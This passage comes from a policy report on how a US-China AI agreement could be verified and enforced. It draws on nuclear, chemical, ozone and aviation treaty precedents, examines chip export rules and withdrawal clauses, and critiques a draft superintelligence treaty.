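But these laws protect people who report to their own authorities. An engineer who told a foreign inspectorate about a secret government project could go to prison for spying. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, served 18 years in prison. A treaty could require governments to protect such people, though a government already breaking the treaty might ignore that requirement too. Harack and colleagues would use interviews and tips alongside technical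 checks, because interviews and tips are quick to set up but too unreliable to be the basis of an agreement.

### How many visits are enough?

The following arithmetic uses invented numbers. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres, 4 of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 18 at random in a year, the New START quota. They miss every breach only if all 4 guilty sites are among the 182 they don't visit:

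(182 × 181 × 180 × 179) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.68

So inspectors have about a 32% chance of visiting at least one site in violation. With 60 visits the chance rises to about 76%, and they would need 87 visits to reach the IAEA's 90%.

This assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit and that the breach lasts all year. If they recognise a breach only half the time, 18 visits have about a 17% chance of detecting one. If the breach is a three-month training run, inspectors would make only four or five of their 18 visits during it, with an 8 to 10% chance of reaching a site in breach.

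Other evidence can make the same number of visits more effective. If power records and satellite images rule out violations at 100 of the sites, 18 visits to the remaining 100 have a 55% chance of finding a violation. Cameras, seals and stored records would also help, because an inspector could use them to discover a violation after it had ended.

An irregularity doesn't prove a violation. If four of 200 sites are breaking the rules and a check wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, it will produce about four false alarms, as many as there are guilty sites. The IAEA often responds to an unclear finding by taking a complete new inventory, which is slow and expensive, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). If doubts remain, its board can report a state to the UN Security Council because the agency can't confirm that the state is complying, even without proof that it is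 making a weapon. Under New START, the two governments discussed their doubts in a private commission, and each then made its own judgement.

A US-China agreement on AI would probably have to work the same way at first, since neither government would let an outside body decide whether it had broken the agreement. The two governments could still agree in advance on what counts as a serious discrepancy and how long the other side has to explain it.

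### Sites that nobody declared

Even visiting all 200 listed sites would not reveal a secret one. Inspectors can randomly sample only the sites on the list, and a government would leave a secret site off it.

The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, which came close to making a bomb in secret facilities. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which requires a state to report more of its nuclear activities and allow visits to suspicious places at short notice. But inspectors still need to know where to look. Baker finds that in three of the four countries where the agency investigated undeclared sites, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence services. One of the three is Iran. Baker is persuaded by analysts who think American intelligence told the agency about Iran's programme before an opposition group, which usually gets the credit, exposed it.

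Inspectors had the same trouble in Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government declared fewer than 30 chemical-weapons sites. In 2025, after the government fell, the OPCW said there might be more than 100.

For AI, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres. If the registry of chips is complete, those diverted to a secret data centre will show up as missing. Starting the registry early would help, because every chip sold before it begins makes the count less certain. Powerful gaming chips are another gap, and Harack and colleagues note that governments might have to regulate these chips or limit their capabilities.

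A registry can show that chips are missing but not where they went, so inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared places. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of the 15-member council would have to approve each challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes such inspections much easier to launch, since they go ahead unless three quarters of its council objects, yet no government has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would remove the political obstacle, but if the triggers produced many false alarms, governments would soon tire of sending inspectors to data centres that had followed the rules.

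### Dual use, pay and speed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise three objections to copying arms-control inspections, one of which is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much harder than identifying a substance. But sarin is an unusually easy case. Uranium is also dual-use, and the IAEA handles that by tracking all of it. A compute cap similarly covers every large training run, so the objection is much stronger against rules about what a model can do.

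Pay is a more practical problem. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how an AI inspectorate should recruit. It would not need top engineers for every job. Most nuclear inspectors count, measure and check seals, and AI inspectors could do much the same with chips. Paying 100 specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, two thirds of what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. Governments could afford that if they thought the danger was serious. Conflicts of interest would be harder to resolve, because engineers might not give up shares in their companies, and a rival might not trust inspectors who had recently worked for those companies.

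The last objection is that AI changes too quickly for fixed inspection procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still mostly work, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect inspectors to revise their procedures continuously. Procedures for tracking chips should need less revision than those for testing models, because a data centre's equipment changes more slowly than the software running on it.

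Baker would start with a limited system that governments can expand, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors would gain experience, and governments would get used to them. However, the IAEA's powers grew only after Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a nuclear weapon. With AI, governments might not allow stronger inspections until after the kind of accident that inspections were meant to prevent.

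## Rewards, penalties and withdrawal

Inspectors can establish that a state has broken an agreement, but states also need reasons to join, comply and stay. Treaties have used money, technology, trade bans and diplomatic penalties as incentives, and some of these have worked much better than others.

### Help for states that join

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives its members a right to civilian nuclear energy, and members that have the technology promise to share it with the rest. The treaty doesn't set how much they must share. Much of the help goes through the IAEA, which supports cancer treatment and pest control as well as reactors.

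States don't have to join the NPT to get this help. The IAEA assists its own members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters also exempted India from their rule against selling to countries that keep some nuclear sites closed to inspectors.

Civilian nuclear assistance can also help a country build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, although some may have sought the assistance because they already wanted a bomb.

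The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries covers the extra cost of replacing ozone-destroying chemicals, for instance when a refrigerator factory needs new equipment. China and India stayed out of the protocol in 1987, partly because of this cost. Members created the fund in 1990 with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also had ten more years than rich ones to phase out the chemicals.

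The committee that runs the fund has seven seats each for rich and poor countries, and its decisions need a majority of both groups. The committee can also tie payments to results. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to close its production of CFCs, in instalments that depended on verified cuts. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned CFC, and later traced a large part of them to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

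The fund had an easier job than the nuclear exporters, because helping a factory stop using CFCs did not give it a new way to break the rules. A similar fund for AI could pay poorer countries to set up incident reporting or give them cheap access to tested models. Most of these countries are not training frontier models, so they would give up little by joining. But China would give up something far more valuable than CFCs, and no fund is likely to cover that loss.

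### Trade bans, sanctions and lost votes

The Montreal Protocol also punished countries for staying out. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also stopped importing some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined left non-members with fewer suppliers and customers. People often cite South Korea, which exported a lot of manufactured goods and joined in 1992, as a country that the trade ban persuaded.

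Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues want certified countries to refuse goods made with uncertified AI, but customs officers would have the same difficulty identifying them.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, but nobody can say how much the fund and the trade ban each contributed, because both began at about the same time, while substitutes for CFCs were getting cheaper. Countries also combined trade restrictions with funding. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories.

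In theory, referral to the UN Security Council is a harsher penalty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the Council imposed sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. Iran faced UN sanctions within a year of its referral in 2006. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, though separate American and European sanctions on its oil and banks had probably hurt it more than the UN's. The board also reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, but Russia and China opposed any action and the Council took none. The United States and China could each veto a resolution punishing its own AI programme.

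The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could punish Syria without the Security Council's approval. After investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, the members voted 87 to 15 in April 2021, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Syria was still bound by the convention and had to admit inspectors, but Bashar al-Assad's government never fully accounted for its chemical weapons. Losing one vote among 193 mattered little to it. A seat on a small council that set compute limits would matter far more, but a great power that lost such a seat might leave the agreement.

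### Five exits

States usually have a legal way out of arms-control treaties.

| Exit | What the treaty required | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan, Washington Naval Treaty** | Two years' notice, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Gave notice in December 1934 |
| **North Korea, NPT** | Three months' notice, with reasons, to the other members and the Security Council | Gave notice in 1993 and suspended it; left in 2003 with one day's notice |
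| **United States, ABM Treaty** | Six months' notice, with reasons | Gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| **United States, INF Treaty** | Six months' notice, with reasons | Gave notice in February 2019 and left in August |
| **Russia, New START** | Three months' notice, with reasons, to withdraw; nothing on suspension | Suspended its participation in February 2023, without withdrawing |

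All of these except the naval treaty allow a state to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the condition is easy to meet.

The NPT's three-month notice period helped most in 1993, when North Korea announced that it would withdraw. American diplomats used the time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal had collapsed by January 2003, when North Korea again announced that it was leaving. It said it needed to wait only one more day because it had served the rest of its notice in 1993. Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate and that the United States considers North Korea in breach of the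 treaty. (His survey gives the notice period as six months, but the treaty says three.) North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it, saying it prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia had six months to object but did not change Bush's mind, though the two countries signed a short treaty on warhead numbers during that time. Two days after the ABM Treaty ended, the United States began building a missile-defence site in Alaska.

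The United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and left the treaty for that reason. Both countries stopped observing the treaty as soon as the six-month notice period began, so the notice period protected neither of them. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty. It did not reverse its decision, but the notice gave its rivals time to prepare. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits ended.

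After suspending its participation in New START, Russia repeatedly said it would respect the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but could not make Russia resume inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021, so keeping the limits after February 2026 required a new agreement. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no formal agreement followed. Perry World House attributes the lack of an agreement to the war in Ukraine and American worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small.

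An AI agreement would need a rule for suspension as well as withdrawal. Otherwise, a government could switch off the monitoring at its data centres, declare that it was still obeying the compute cap, and never give notice of withdrawal.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Access to American chips is the most obvious reward or penalty the United States could use with China. Washington has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and many Chinese developers responded by renting computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). In mid-November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Mint reports that the Treasury and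 the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives this threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 758 H100s by the conversion used in the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty. At full speed, these chips could reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, so the American rule allows far more computing than the treaty would.

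Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

The same rule formally removed an export control on model weights, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. That makes access to models weaker leverage than access to chips. Developers can still refuse customers, but a government can't take back weights that anyone can download.

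The early effects were uneven. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen told the news agency AFP that the measures were a "total lockdown" in the short term. But companies that build products on existing models noticed little change, and Alibaba said it was training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

It is also unclear how much China wants the chips it can still buy. The most advanced chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent reported few orders and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. However, Chinese analysts privately admit that their AI companies would suffer badly without American chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. Companies may have bought few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad. If so, orders should rise now that renting is harder, unless Beijing discourages companies from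 buying.

### Can the same chips protect a lead and buy a deal?

A penalty only encourages a state to comply if complying would end it. Suppose that access to the best chips is worth V to China, and that joining an AI agreement would cost it C. China expects to get the chips with probability a if it joins and b if it doesn't. The offer is worth accepting only if

(a − b) × V > C

If the United States means to keep China behind whatever China does, its offer of chips gives China no reason to cooperate, however badly China needs them. American officials have given China reason to think this. Bessent has said that American developers must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department filed the November rule three days before Trump met Xi. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions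 "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed.

Supporters of the controls reply that without them there would be nothing to negotiate about. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many China hawks argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to secure a deal that binds both countries by threatening to throttle China's AI development. Their proposal answers the objection only if the United States would lift the controls once China complied,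 which many American politicians would see as giving away the lead.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, considers the controls out of date. He argues that China's leaders have already chosen to use worse chips for a time rather than depend permanently on the United States, so the controls only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. But he did not expect tighter controls to end the safety dialogue, and the Trump-Xi summit went ahead after the November rule.

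Rhodium Group has estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies would rent American chips through large American cloud providers.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looser controls** | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
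| **Strict enforcement** | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows quickly, strict enforcement makes a much smaller difference by 2030. In the formula, V falls as China's own chips improve, so Washington could probably get more in exchange for access now than in a few years. These projections only measure computing power, though, and a country with a fifth of the chips may still build models that are nearly as good.

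Renting out chips would be a better reward than selling them, because the supplier could monitor large training runs and cut off a customer that broke the rules, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund could withhold an instalment. China would dislike this because the United States could also cut it off over Taiwan or a trade dispute. China has leverage too. In 2025 it threatened to cut off supplies of rare-earth elements, and Trump lowered tariffs and sought a truce.

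### Enforcement in the superintelligence draft

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website uses chips as both a reward and a penalty. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Equipment for making chips would be harder to get even for members, because the treaty's agency would first assess whether the buyer might leave. These restrictions could work well on countries that need foreign chips, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did on countries that needed foreign CFCs, but they would have less effect on a country that already makes its own chips.

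A member that suspected another of cheating would notify that state and the agency. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the 15-member council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions include sabotaging AI development by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. The draft describes them as a last resort. Except in an emergency, governments should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and must not be a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. A government that takes them must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it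 will stop.

These safeguards have a large gap. Any member may attack on "credible evidence", and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked might not feel bound by it.

The draft also allows attacks on non-members, which would not have made the promise and, under international law, are not bound by a treaty they have not accepted. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and most governments would struggle to describe a training run as one.

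A member could leave with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or destroy them under supervision. It could still be attacked after leaving if it seemed to be developing superintelligence. These terms would stop a country from using membership to build up its AI industry and then leaving, but they would also make joining very risky. A government that doubted whether the treaty would last might prefer never to sign, and one that wanted to leave might suspend its participation instead, as Russia has done.

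### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which great powers would restrain one another without any agreement. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals could spy on it and covertly interfere with its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. They also recommend building data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that governments don't misread one another.

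The main advantage of threatening to attack a rival's AI project, rather than negotiating a treaty, is that it requires neither trust nor Senate approval. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to attack first, while still guessing what the project might produce. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem.

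Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government puts the loss from a rival's superintelligence at 100 and the loss from attacking at 10. It would gain on average by attacking whenever it thought the rival had more than a 10% chance of success. If it attacked at that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway. The more a government fears superintelligence, the less evidence it needs to attack, and this also applies to "credible evidence" under the draft treaty.

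Past attacks on nuclear programmes give little reason to think that force would work against AI programmes. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate had not succeeded when Perry World House reviewed them in 2026. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Unlike China and the United States, none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

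Finke mentions a less violent possibility, in which members of an agreement hold keys to each other's AI chips. A government that caught a rival cheating would withhold its key to stop the rival's AI development. Nobody has built such a system on that scale, and a government might also withhold its key over an unrelated dispute. Finke therefore assumes that members would lack this power and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

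### When should a limit on AI end?

A state has less reason to leave an agreement if it can see how the limits will eventually be lifted. Finke surveyed eight arrangements, including START, the naval treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

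He then graded seven ways of deciding when to raise a compute cap. His criteria included accuracy, meaning that the condition for raising the cap is met only when the danger has fallen, and sovereignty, meaning that states keep enough freedom to change their minds.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
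| **A fixed date** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A joint global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| **Progress in safety and preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Conditions that members agree later** | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke values accuracy most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His grades are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. For example, he gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but also says that safe use of weaker models would be only weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

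Progress in safety is the most accurate basis for raising the cap, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have raised the cap too early.

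Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider harm to society. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

Finke's proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research before the Montreal Protocol set limits. Finke would set the limits at the start and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later. The weakness is the deadline, because if the agreement ends unless everyone extends it, a government that wants to resume large training runs can refuse every proposal and wait for it to expire. If the cap instead stayed in place until the members agreed to raise it, the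 most cautious government could keep it there by refusing every proposal.

### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a non-member that was far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members would then need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

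The reasoning works if the members notice the construction on its first day. Suppose instead that building takes B months, the members discover it after d months, and training takes everyone equally long. They can then afford a notice period of at most

N = B − d

If B is four months and noticing takes two, N is only two months. Members who gave four months' notice would finish training two months after the newcomer, unless they had bigger data centres or better methods. But a country that had been far behind would probably build more slowly than the world's fastest builders. If it needed 12 months, the fastest planned time for building a gigawatt data centre, members could give ten months' notice and still keep up.

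The result also depends heavily on the cap. Finke assumes that a run at the cap would need about as much computing as one American data centre now contributes to a frontier run. Under the superintelligence draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 128 H100s in an existing building could do the run, so B would be close to zero and no notice period would be short enough. Finke acknowledges that his figure would change if building became quicker at the smallest scale the agreement restricts. Under a low cap, members would have to rely on tracking chips and keeping them from non-members, because they could not count on leaving in time.

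Finke's calculation protects the country that wants to leave, while the draft treaty's 12-month withdrawal period protects the other countries by giving them time to remove its chips. If the United States left Finke's agreement, China would have four months' warning before the Americans could legally start a large training run, and perhaps seven before they finished one. That might be enough time for China to restart its own programme, but not to renegotiate an agreement that had taken years.

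Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. But the naval treaty did have an exit, and Japan used it. Unlike the other two treaties, it barred members from leaving for about 14 years and required two years' notice to leave at the end of that period. This is a better argument for a fixed initial period than for having no exit. Fourteen years is a very long time in AI, though, and a government unsure what its rivals will be able to build in two years is unlikely to commit itself for that long.

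## Why some negotiations concluded and others stalled

Exit clauses and penalties matter only if governments first agree on a text. Comparing negotiations over the same or similar technologies helps explain why some end in agreement. The ban on cluster munitions has no close counterpart, but it shows what states can achieve without the great powers.

| Negotiation | Years | Sticking point | Outcome |
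|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | 1946–49 | Whether the United States would give up its bombs before or after controls began | No agreement |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | 1965–68 | Whether West Germany could share control of NATO's nuclear weapons | Washington dropped its plan for a joint nuclear force |
| **Partial test ban** | 1958–63 | How many inspections to allow for suspected underground tests | The parties left underground tests out |
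| **Comprehensive test ban** | 1977–80, 1994–96 | Disarmament promises, and whose ratification to require | A text that is still not in force |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | 1980–92 | Inspections of any site at short notice | Hosts may shield unrelated secrets |
| **Biological weapons protocol** | 1995–2001 | Whether visits would catch cheats, and what they would expose | The United States rejected the draft |
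| **Chicago: safety rules** | 37 days in 1944 | No serious one | The Chicago Convention |
| **Chicago: commercial air rights** | 37 days in 1944 | Routes, fares and the number of flights | Governments settled them later, two at a time |
| **Cluster munitions** | 2007–08 | Exemptions, and joint operations with non-members | Members exempted some newer weapons and allowed joint operations |

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

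In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium and run every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only once the controls were working. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the controls.

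The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 31 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go further without Soviet consent. The commission stopped meeting in July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on a bomb that Americans already knew how to build. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. But Stalin had made building a Soviet bomb a top priority in August 1945, and he might have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory.

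Negotiators finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty about three years after the first American and Soviet drafts. The Soviet Union's main objection was to a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, in which West Germany would have taken part. The United States gave up the fleet, and in August 1967 the two countries presented identical drafts to the other negotiators. States without nuclear weapons then obtained promises of civilian nuclear technology and future disarmament talks, as well as a provision that the treaty would come up for renewal after 25 years.

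Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. That seems right, although the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also locked in the lead of five nuclear powers over everyone else. Most countries accepted this because they didn't want a bomb, or wanted one less than they feared their neighbours getting one. India refused, and France and China joined only in 1992. The treaty also required far less of the superpowers than Baruch had proposed, since neither gave up any weapons. So it may have succeeded partly because its demands were modest, and the superpowers' mutual vulnerability may matter less than the comparison suggests.

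### Leaving out the underground tests

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world began to protest against fallout. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries in both Cold War blocs met in Geneva. They agreed that about 170 monitoring posts on land, with help from ships and aircraft, could detect most explosions down to 5 kilotons.

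Diplomats began negotiating a test ban that October. Within months, new underground tests led American scientists to report that small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The United States therefore wanted more inspections, and the Soviet Union suspected it of wanting to spy. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

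That July, American, British and Soviet negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and they finished in eleven days. Explosions in the air, under water and in space are hard to hide, so the treaty did not need inspectors. To win over his generals, President John F. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

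The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Countries have carried out about 1,500 underground tests, most of them after 1963. The partial ban may even have delayed a full one, because the public had been protesting mainly about fallout.

By the time talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban reopened in 1994, seismologists had largely solved the monitoring problem. But the conference in Geneva works by consensus, and in August 1996 India blocked the text. India complained that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by any date, and that the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and three against. This bypassed India's veto of the text, but the treaty still cannot enter into force without ratification by India, the United States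 and China.

The treaty seems to have had some effect anyway. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test.

### Chemical plants and biology laboratories

Negotiators in Geneva spent twelve years on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice, which many people assumed the Soviet Union would refuse. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the idea, and American and British officials began to worry about their own secret sites. The solution was "managed access", under which the host must let inspectors in but may cover equipment or switch off computers unrelated to chemical weapons.

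Iraq's use of gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s showed that the danger was real, which helped negotiators conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical industry also helped. Companies met government negotiators in Canberra in 1989, and some let officials practise inspections at their plants. They wanted to dissociate themselves from poison gas and make sure the rules were tolerable. The convention provided for trade restrictions on non-members, and American chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them $600 million a year in sales. The US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

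From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the treaty. By 2001 they had a draft of about 210 pages that provided for declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. On 25 July that year the United States rejected it, saying it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. No other government openly rejected the whole draft, although several had tried to weaken it. Wan and colleagues write more broadly that "major powers" blocked the protocol.

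Biological weapons programs are harder to detect by inspection than chemical ones. A useful arsenal of nerve agent weighs tonnes, but someone can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a small sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. American drug companies opposed routine visits, partly because an inspector could carry away a sample of an organism that can take years of research to develop. They had less to gain from an agreement than the chemical companies did, since the protocol didn't threaten their exports in the same way.

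AI developers are closer to the position of the drug companies, because a model's weights are expensive to produce and small enough to steal. Managed access might still work, because inspectors who only have to count chips or check the size of a training run don't need to see the weights.

### Thirty-seven days in Chicago

Chicago provides the cleanest comparison, because the same delegates discussed safety and commerce at the same conference. Between 1 November and 7 December 1944, they agreed on common technical rules and a permanent organisation to maintain them, but not on which airlines could fly where, how often and at what price.

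The United States had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft during the war and expected to dominate air travel after it. American delegates wanted airlines to compete freely. Britain, which had concentrated on bombers and fighters, wanted an international authority to share out flights. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body own the airlines on the main routes.

The delegates at the 1944 Chicago aviation conference put the technical rules in the convention and moved the disputed commercial rights to a separate agreement. Few countries joined that agreement, and the United States announced in 1946 that it was leaving. In February 1946, Washington and London reached a compromise in Bermuda that regulated fares but set no quota on flights, and other pairs of countries copied it.

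Unequal starting positions therefore blocked the commercial deal but not the safety deal. Britain could accept American ideas about runway lights without losing passengers to American airlines. But AI developers compete on the capability and speed of their models, and a safety rule that delays a release affects both. Like runway lighting standards, incident-reporting rules would interfere less with competition than a compute cap would.

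### A ban without the great powers

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some explode years later when a child picks them up. Negotiators in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) couldn't agree to ban them because the CCW requires consensus. In February 2007, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo instead.

Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the CCW: states committed to a goal before they negotiated, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes, and included civil society groups. The states agreed on a text in Dublin in May 2008. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since.

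They also claim that the ban on cluster munitions has damaged the reputation of countries that use them. There is some support for this. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the political climate and weak demand. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania left the convention because it feared a Russian attack.

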